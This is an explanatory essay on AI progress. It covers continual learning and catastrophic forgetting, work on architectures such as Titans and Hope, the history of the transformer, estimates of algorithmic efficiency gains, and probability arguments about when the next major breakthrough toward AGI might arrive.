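People get better at a job by doing it. After a year, a shop manager knows which supplier delivers late and which customers will complain, much of which was never in a handbook. A language model doing the same work has the same weights in its hundredth week as in its first. Continual learning would let it learn from new experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, notes that researchers often describe continual learning as a major missing component of modern AI. It has become one of the most popular candidates for the missing method that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could not identify.

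### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A user's praise or correction doesn't change the weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. When a chatbot seems to remember a customer, it is because the company keeps notes in a separate database and adds them to the model's input.

Freezing a model after release has advantages. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be abusive. Tests from before the release would also be poor evidence about the model a month later. According to the keynote, many existing methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a model that doesn't change.

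But Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that continuing to train a network on new data usually works badly, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. Developers commonly discard the old network instead and train another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

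### How a second task damages the first

In a neural network, each skill depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many skills. The smallest possible illustration has two weights and computes

output = w₁a + w₂b

from two inputs, a and b. Task A is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Task B is to answer 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Both weights start at zero.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
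|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on A raises both weights equally until each is 1. Training on B then raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because b is 0 and so w₂ has no effect on the error. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 on A. The training examples no longer included A, so nothing stopped w₁ from rising. The last row shows that the network could fit both tasks, and would have learned both if the examples had been mixed.

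Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. One older remedy, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. In the example, this would hold w₁ close to 1, which protects A but makes B hard to learn.

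### Fast and slow memory

People forget too, but usually gradually. A common explanation is that the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores each new experience in a group of neurons that overlaps little with the groups for other memories. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and works more like an artificial network.

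*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hippocampus replays recent patterns during sleep, in time with the brain's rhythms, which strengthens the memories and helps move them to the cortex. The cortex probably avoids much forgetting because it receives the new material repeatedly, in small amounts, alongside older memories.

A language model has a rough equivalent of each system. Its context, the text it is currently working with, is fast memory, and its weights are slow memory. Given one example of an invented word, a model can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. But nothing moves from the context to the weights, so the model loses the word when the conversation ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

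### A child's words and a model's tokens

The slow kind of learning also uses data very inefficiently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that people learn much better from little information than existing algorithms do. As a rough comparison, a child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 130 million by the age of 18. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), roughly 100,000 times as many.

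Part of this gap reflects how much the model can do. No teenager can write in dozens of languages, program and summarise case law all at once. But training a model on less data doesn't give it a teenager's abilities. Behrouz and colleagues trained a standard transformer with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, still more than 700 times the child's total. It averaged 53% on eight tests of language and common sense, and guessing would get half the answers right on several of them.

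Children also see and touch things, and other people answer them. But sight can't explain most of the difference, because blind children learn to talk on a broadly similar schedule. Acting and getting a response may matter more, and a network that only reads can't do that.

The human genome is too small to support another reply, that evolution has already trained the child and a newborn should therefore count as a pre-trained model. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, nearly 900 times as much. Genes can carry a plan for the brain, some instincts and a way of learning, but they can't carry anything like the weights of a trained language model, and none contains English vocabulary or the rules of the road.

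So evolution was probably more like designing architectures and training rules than like pre-training. It should count as prior training for instincts such as an ant's walk, but for reading, chemistry or driving, it mostly explains why people have a good learning method. This gives some support to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders because it suggests that a far more efficient method exists, though engineers may not need it if data and computation stay cheap enough.

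### Notes and long inputs

The simplest remedy is to have an agent write what it has learned to a file and read the file before its next task, without changing the model's weights. When there are too many notes to read, software searches them and adds only the relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

Developers have also greatly increased the amount a model can take in at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates to about 25 novels. Even so, an agent that read and wrote 10,000 tokens an hour would fill that space in five working weeks. When the space runs out, the model usually writes a summary and continues from there, losing anything the summary leaves out.

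Better memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, with no change to its weights. But a model doesn't always use the information in its context well. Behrouz and colleagues had a model learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. It could translate either language into English when it learned that one alone, but when it learned one after the other, its performance fell almost to its level without the material.

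Models can also give a note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay based partly on informal use, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. The essay predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027 as models get better at handling it.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether good notes and large contexts could replace continual learning for every practical purpose. This is plausible for facts, instructions and records of past decisions. It is less plausible for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as wood carving, which nobody becomes good at just by reading another carver's notes, however complete.

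### Training again on stored experience

Developers can also store a record of what happened at work and train the model on it later. If they mix in a sample of the old data, the network behaves more like the last row of the table than the second. Companies already do a slow version of this when they train a new model on newer data. This works at the largest scale, but it is expensive, and the model learns nothing between releases.

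A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the network's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights. With B only eight columns wide and A only eight rows high, the correction has 64,000. Switching it off restores the original model, so the old skills are safe. But such a small correction can't hold a large new skill, and Transformer compares using it for one to turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual with sticky notes.

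Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested Synapse, a method for adding knowledge of new events to language models. So that no model would already know the answers, they invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup. A language model turned each scenario into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the researchers trained existing models on this material. Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% with an alternative method, according to Inc. Russia. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 74% and 63%.

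Synapse did best on questions that required connecting several events. It sometimes did worse than an ordinary database search on exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. The researchers have not yet tested whether it can keep up with real news. It is also a way of adding facts, which notes can already do fairly well. Learning to run a shop would be a harder test.

### Weights that change during use

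Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, comes closer to the brain's arrangement. The main network stays frozen, while a small memory network M keeps learning as it reads. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, which are like a face and the name that belongs to it. In simplified form, M changes by

M ← αM − η × slope of |M(k) − v|²

If M already gives the right value for the key, the slope is close to zero and M hardly changes. A surprising value produces a large error and so a large change. The number η sets the speed of learning. α is slightly below 1, so old associations fade unless they are renewed.

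The largest version of Titans that Behrouz and colleagues tested has 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 56.8% on the eight language tests, 3.4 points above the standard transformer. After training for a test that scatters facts through a very long text, Titans did well on texts of up to about a million tokens, but its performance fell quickly on longer ones.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without gradient descent. The model received graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and could test an edit up to 20 times. In eight reported sessions with the team's second procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*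 (2026). Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

That result is notable if others can reproduce it, which nobody is known to have done. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on each other. Test-time training on ARC puzzles has the same limitation, because the program discards its trained copy after each puzzle. Neither method amounts to learning on the job, which requires keeping improvements from one task to the next.

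### Google's Hope

Hope, an experimental architecture from Google, has parts that learn at several speeds. In a standard transformer, the working context changes with every token, while the large blocks that store knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues fill in the range between these extremes with a chain of blocks. Block number i collects the gradients from Cᵢ tokens and then makes one update:

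θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × (sum of the gradients over the last Cᵢ tokens)

Here θᵢ stands for the block's weights. A fast block, with a small C, adapts quickly but also soon overwrites its contents. A slow block changes less often, so it keeps its contents longer. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it, and training connects the blocks so that the fast block can recover it. Hope combines the chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to adjust its own keys, values and learning speed.

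The team trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. They also adapted Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion weights by letting their blocks update at different speeds and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The adapted models learned to sort banking queries and other short texts into a growing number of categories more accurately than models using elastic weight consolidation or examples in the context. In the test with two languages, the version with three extra levels of memory recovered almost all the translation skill that the ordinary model had lost.

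Hope's most striking result is its steady performance on texts of 10 million tokens, whereas large models such as GPT-4 failed at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. But Hope was fine-tuned for the test and the large models were not. Without fine-tuning, Hope's performance can also drop considerably.

Compressing a text into weights also loses detail. When models had to find one item among several similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, the standard transformer succeeded 61% of the time and Hope 15%. A variant of Hope that kept the transformer's attention mechanism, which gives access to every earlier token, matched the transformer. Future systems may therefore need both kinds of memory, as people seem to.

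Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), says the approach aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper is more cautious, saying that forgetting is not solved in general and naturally results from fitting new information into a network of limited size. R1 has more than 80 times as many weights as the largest model the team adapted, and nobody has published a comparable test at R1's scale.

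### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, studied this loss of plasticity with Dohare and other colleagues at the University of Alberta. In one experiment, they trained a network on thousands of image tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses, so later tasks were no harder on average. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

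One cause is that many units go dormant. A unit that outputs zero for nearly every input gets almost no gradient, so training can't easily revive it. Other units become near copies of each other. The network then has fewer useful units for learning new skills.

The group's remedy is continual backpropagation. It is ordinary gradient descent with one addition, a running score of how useful each unit is:

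usefulness ← 0.99 × usefulness + 0.01 × |unit's output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Every so often, the algorithm replaces the least useful unit with a new one. In a layer of 512 units, this happened about once every 200 updates. The new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. The algorithm also protects it from replacement for a while, because otherwise it would remove the unit at once for its low score.

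On the image tasks, continual backpropagation kept the network learning, apparently indefinitely. It also worked for a simulated four-legged robot that had to relearn to walk whenever the friction of the floor changed. With the standard algorithm, the robot's performance collapsed even when the friction stayed the same. In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 kinds of image, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed that gap.

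The group did not test large language models, because a systematic study takes thousands of times as much computation as training one network. A much older technique, penalizing large weights, also preserved plasticity in several of the tests, so the problem, though real, may not need a very new solution.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't establish that. In the test with 100 kinds of image, the group kept training the network on the old kinds to study plasticity separately from forgetting.

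His wider programme is based on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation and needs constant correction. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta research institute Amii, outlines a design in which every part keeps learning and every weight has its own learned step size. Such a system could change reliable weights very little and others quickly, which might reduce forgetting. So far it is a research plan, and its stated goal, a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, is very distant.

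### The forecast for 2026

In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Richard Sutton thinks the problem is more fundamental. According to the summary of his position in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), scaling up language models will never be enough, and a new architecture that learns on the job would make the separate training phase unnecessary.

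Others expected the problem to be solved soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it a puzzle that distracts clever people, arguing that further scaling of existing systems would produce a result indistinguishable from human learning.

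Judging by public evidence up to late November 2026, Douglas's forecast has not strictly come true, because no leading model keeps learning new skills from its work for months while retaining its old ones. Synapse only adds a batch of facts, the Illinois model starts afresh each session, and Hope is too small to be a leading model. Anthropic may have better results that it hasn't published.

Douglas has a case if "satisfying" is read loosely enough to include good notes. Coding agents became useful in late 2025 without, as far as Wiblin could tell, any progress on continual learning. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't do much valuable work without it. But programming is an unusually easy case, because the code is a written record of nearly everything done so far, and a model can read it at the start of each session. In many other workplaces, most of the knowledge isn't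 written down.

If notes and regular retraining are enough for most jobs, learning on the job won't require a breakthrough. If the solution is more like Hope, it would be a new method within deep learning, and Patel would have been right about the obstacle even if his date was off.

### A hundred soufflés, one at a time

A machine that learned only as fast as a person might not be ready by 2043. The second step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation is therefore finding a way for AGI to learn faster than humans, which they gave a 40% chance. People learn most skills by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that learning a complex profession this way takes 20 to 30 years, counting from infancy. A faster computer can think more between attempts, but it can't shorten the attempts themselves, such as the time a soufflé takes to rise. If human-like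 learning arrived only shortly before 2043, they argue, the artificial chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073.

How serious this is depends on the skill, because

learning time = number of rounds × time until the result is known

Baking a hundred soufflés at an hour each takes about four days without a break, which is short enough to be practical. If an advertising campaign takes three months to show results, running a hundred of them one after another would take 25 years. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 rounds, which would last 14 months at an hour per round and more than 28 years at a day per round.

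Many copies of an AI can practise at once and pool their experience. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic estimated that ten thousand copies would cut the calendar time at least tenfold, from 30 years to three or less. Developers also need to educate an AI only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that developers could save an AI with a chemistry degree and send copies of it to learn every branch of chemistry at the same time.

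Pooling the copies' experience may even reduce forgetting. If the copies do thousands of different jobs on the same day, that experience is already mixed, like the examples in the last row of the table, so developers would need stored examples only for skills that no copy is currently using.

But copies help less when each attempt builds on the result of the last, as with the soufflés. The paper also gives the example of a manager explaining how to restock the shelves, which takes just as long however many copies listen.

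Sanders agreed with nearly all of the critic's points about parallel practice, but he still thought contact with the real world would be a bottleneck. Wherever a simulator is inaccurate, the copies need real cars, kitchens or customers, and someone has to judge the results. The problem gets worse the later the algorithms arrive, since AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. He struggled to imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor through mass trial and error on children. But he allowed that it might instead master AI research first and transfer what it had learned to swimming lessons, without putting children at risk.

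Despite strong evolutionary pressure to shorten childhood, people still take much longer to grow up than almost any other animal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite this as a reason to doubt that engineers can greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. The comparison is weak because evolution had no way to copy an adult's brain or merge the experience of thousands of adults.

Language models have since avoided much of the long apprenticeship. The paper discussed whether huge records of human activity might produce a "collegiate" AI that could then learn advanced jobs quickly, and rated this unlikely to work in time. For much written work, pre-training followed by reasoning training has come close to producing such an AI. But swimming instructors leave far fewer records, and a beginner's mistakes have to be stopped before they cause harm.

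## The transformer, and how often such advances come

If continual learning or some other gap needs a new method, the history of AI gives a rough idea of how long finding one might take. The transformer is the best recent example of such an advance. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation.

### What recurrent networks could not do efficiently

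Before 2017 the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is word number t, and hₜ is the summary after processing it. The most successful type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra parts that protect older information, but it processes words in the same order.

That order wastes computing power. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network can't start on summary 500 until it has finished summary 499, which leaves much of the chip idle. Links between distant words are also hard to learn. In a text of 1,000 words, the first word can affect the last only through 999 updates of the summary, and the gradient has to pass back through the same updates during training.

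### Attention, step by step

A transformer compares words with each other directly, through a calculation called attention. In "The dog was tired because it had run all day", for example, a transformer can compare "it" with "dog".

1. The network represents each word as a list of 512 numbers. Learned tables of weights turn each list into three shorter ones of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of "it" describes what sort of word would be relevant to it, the key of "dog" describes "dog" for the purpose of matching, and the value of "dog" is the information that "dog" can pass on.
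2. To score a pair of words, the network multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, adds up the products and divides by 8, the square root of 64.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word with score s gets eˢ divided by the sum of that quantity over all the words.
4. The new representation of "it" is the average of all the values, using these weights.

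Suppose "dog" scores 2, "tired" scores 1 and "because" scores 0, and ignore the other words. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so "it" takes on information mostly from "dog".

Without the division by 8, the network might hardly learn. If the numbers in the lists were random with a variance of 1, the sum of 64 products would have a variance of 64, and so a typical size of 8. The undivided scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, which would give "dog" more than 99.9% of the weight. Small changes to the scores would then barely change the weights, so gradient descent would have almost no slope to follow.

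Each layer makes eight such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned tables, so it can track several kinds of relationship at once. A small ordinary network then processes the result for each word. Attention does not depend on word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers that marks each word's position.

All the comparisons within a layer can run at the same time, and any two words are one step apart, however long the text. In training, the part of the transformer that generates text can predict every word of a known text at once, as long as the program hides the later words from each prediction. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons and one of 2,000 words needs four million.

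### From a translation program to ChatGPT

The larger of the two main models trained for three and a half days on eight chips. It scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4. In English-to-French translation, the transformer beat the best combination by only half a point, but it needed about a fiftieth of the computation.

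Researchers had already been adding attention to recurrent networks, so the transformer's main change was to remove the recurrent part. Nobody in 2017 could have predicted from a two-point gain in BLEU, a measure of translation quality, that the design would one day be used to write software. ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on a transformer, came five years after the paper, and companies spent most of that time making the models larger.

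### How fast algorithms improve

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation, so it gives a way to compare such inventions with the purchase of more chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2014 and 2023 the physical computation behind leading models grew about a million times. Over the same period, better algorithms did as much good as another 22,000 times would have done. Effective compute therefore grew by

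1,000,000 × 22,000 = 22 billion times

The two factors multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. A million is 10 to the power 6 and 22,000 is about 10 to the power 4.3, so physical computation accounts for 6 ÷ 10.3, or about 58%, of the growth.

The 22,000 comes from a statistical fit. The team collected 231 language models and started from a known law for the error in predicting text, which in simplified form is

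error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more in each later year, as if newer algorithms enlarged the model and the dataset, and looked for the rate that best matched the data. The computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. That is a gain of almost three times a year.

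A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used a broader measure of skill. It put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. Others draw a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with the least computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

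Two teams ran experiments instead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with and without particular inventions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from seven different years with public datasets from those years. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviews most of these numbers. The review's author, Anson Ho, led two of the studies it covers.

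| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | Small experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | Statistical fit to text-prediction errors |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | Statistical fit to benchmark scores |
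| Epoch AI | All training | 10×, probably between 2× and 50× | Ho's judgement |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | Line through the most efficient models |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, calls it striking that three sources, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, agree on a rate of algorithmic progress of 3× or 4× a year. The table suggests that the agreement was partly luck.

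The highest figures measure how little computation a developer needs to match a level of performance that someone else has already reached. A small model can do this by training on a larger model's answers, and the usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example of such distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. Distillation doesn't help a developer trying to surpass the best existing model. Extrapolating from a few models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. Continued for a year, that rate would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times.

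The statistical fits have a different weakness. They assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Epoch AI, dropping that assumption might make the yearly growth in the 2024 estimate as much as nine times slower.

Over the 16 years to 2043, a gain of 2.1 times a year compounds to about 140,000 times, while a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 43 million times. The extrapolation is too sensitive to the annual rate to settle whether current methods will become efficient enough without another breakthrough.

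### A few inventions that grow with scale

Where the gains came from matters more to the question of breakthroughs than their exact rate. A threefold gain per year could come from steady small improvements or from a couple of large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one part of a small transformer at a time, such as the way it encodes positions, and measured how much more computation it then needed. For most parts, the computation less than doubled. All the changes tested between the LSTM and the modern transformer would have cut computation by a factor of 21.7 if their separate effects multiplied, but together they cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

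That is a long way from 22,000. The missing gain turned up when the team trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. To reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer. For a harder level it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the results break down like this:

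352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The middle factor comes from a correction to how developers divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Under a rule from 2020, most of any increase in the budget was supposed to go to larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer makes up 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together make up 88%.

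This helps explain why the 2024 estimate put the transformer's benefit at only about that of 7 times as much computation, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The benefit was calculated as proportionally the same at every size, and much of the later progress was attributed to the passage of time.

Whether algorithms appear to improve can depend on what they are compared with. Suppose a developer trains the same efficient kind of transformer every year, with a growing budget and no new ideas. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. But they show no improvement when compared with an older transformer, because they stay twice as good from year to year. Fast measured progress is therefore compatible with hardly any new inventions since 2017.

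These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had about 20 million weights, and the budgets of 2023 were roughly 100,000 times those of the experiments, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the extrapolated results. The team also left out reinforcement learning and most of the effect of better data.

Data may be the larger omission. Patel and Han found that better datasets improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers started with most of the public web and trained a separate network to predict which pages would improve a model. But Patel and Han also worked at small scale and tested their models mainly on easy multiple-choice questions. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models,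 and that many new designs were valuable mainly because they kept huge training runs from breaking down, which an efficiency figure doesn't measure.

Better data and a larger budget for a transformer both count as improvements of existing methods. If they explain most of the gain since 2017, developers have made much progress with few breakthroughs, and the measured trend does not guarantee another breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, since refinements have added so little. They did not study reasoning training, which by one early estimate improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would.

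### The waiting-time argument

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as betting that another new architecture will bring a gain as big as the one from LSTMs to transformers. The headline goes further than the quotation, because Altman could believe a better architecture exists without believing AGI needs it. He also didn't claim to have found one.

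Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and estimates how long the next big advance would take. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. The transformer was nine years old, so the next advance of its size should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so an advance that large should take about sixteen.

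A short derivation gives the probabilities. Suppose the last advance came a years ago and the next will come after a further T years. If today is a random moment in the gap between them, the share of the gap that has already passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years whenever that share is larger than a/(a + t), so

chance of an advance within t years = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

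This gives a 25% chance of another advance like the transformer within three years and a 50% chance within nine, as Alexander says. January 2043 is about 16 years after December 2026, so the chance by then is 16/25, or 64%, for an advance like the transformer and 16/32, or 50%, for one like deep learning.

The only information about AI in the formula is a date, so the result depends on which date is used. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to today's language models, and each gives a different result.

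| If AGI needs an advance as big as | Age in 2026 | Chance of one by January 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 89% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 64% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 50% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 21% |

Someone who thinks AGI needs a cleverer training method should therefore be much more optimistic than someone who thinks neural networks are the wrong approach. Alexander considers the second view unlikely because the brain is a neural network. LeCun's proposal belongs near the middle of the table because it keeps deep learning but changes what the network predicts.

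### Where the argument could fail

The landmarks come from a list of successes compiled in hindsight, and another historian might choose others. The gaps between them are also very uneven. Forty-three years passed between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning, then only seven until the transformer. If advances of that size arrive at random, at the rate of two in the 59 years since 1967, the chance of another by 2043 is about 42%.

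The field now has far more researchers than it did then, and Alexander expects this to make up for the easiest discoveries having already been made. He thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula predicts. Cheap computing also helps. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, an essay about AGI arising from a new method, estimates that a training run with perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs about $200,000 and will cost about $30,000 in five years. Many small groups could then test ideas at that scale. The same commenter doubts that this alone should raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

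It may also matter that companies have had little reason to look for such advances. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, part of the nine-year gap was a pause in the search, and the next advance could come sooner. Alexander similarly thinks that if scaling stops working, the companies will try proposals they already have, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion.

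That is optimistic about how easy it is to recognise a good proposal. The transformer's advantage was much smaller in small experiments than in large ones, and an even better architecture might look worse than existing ones until somebody spends a great deal of money training a large version. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A company with a hundred candidates and a budget for three large runs could easily pick the wrong three.

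A single advance may not be enough, either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were not sure that only one thing was missing. If AGI needs two inventions as big as the transformer, each with an independent 64% chance of being found by 2043, the chance of getting both by then is 41%. With three it is 26%. The next big advance could also be irrelevant to what AI lacks. The transformer made training on far more text possible, but its weights still don't change after training. A new architecture might cut the price of a model by a factor of fifty without helping a robot pick up a banana.

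The transformer took five years to become useful. If the next advance took as long, it would have to arrive by January 2038, and the chance of one like the transformer arriving in time would fall from 64% to about 55%. Alexander replies that most of those five years were spent building up to large models, and that the data centres now exist. This is convincing for software, but a new way of controlling robots would still need robots, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cover in later steps of their calculation.

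### Whether AI will speed up the search

AI has already discovered some algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and it cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers reported in Nature that a computer had discovered a reinforcement learning rule. Many simulated agents learned many games while an outer training process adjusted the rule they used to learn. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

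The second result is closer to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say is missing, because a learning rule is the kind of thing someone would have to invent. But in both cases people had set up the search, and a computer could score each candidate quickly. An architecture whose advantage appears only in a very large training run can't be scored quickly, so AI may be better at finding small improvements than rare large ones. Improving datasets is well suited to automation, since an AI can filter the data in a new way, train a small model and check its score.

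The companies' own figures mostly concern programming. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code, but Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of staff time. If programming took 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, they would get through about 1.7 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.6). Automation of the remaining tasks, such as deciding which experiment deserves a large budget, could lag behind by many years.

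Some people expect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does it faster. Whether such a loop keeps going by itself depends on a number usually called r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2ʳ. If AI does the research, greater efficiency also means more or better researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, and the process fizzles out.

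Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Ho thinks they need two corrections. They are based on efficiency improving about threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise r. But they also include, as results of research, gains that came from using the transformer at larger scale. A loop that runs on software alone would not have those gains, so correcting for them would lower r. Ho considers an explosive acceleration less likely than he did before looking into the question, but still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold within a year.

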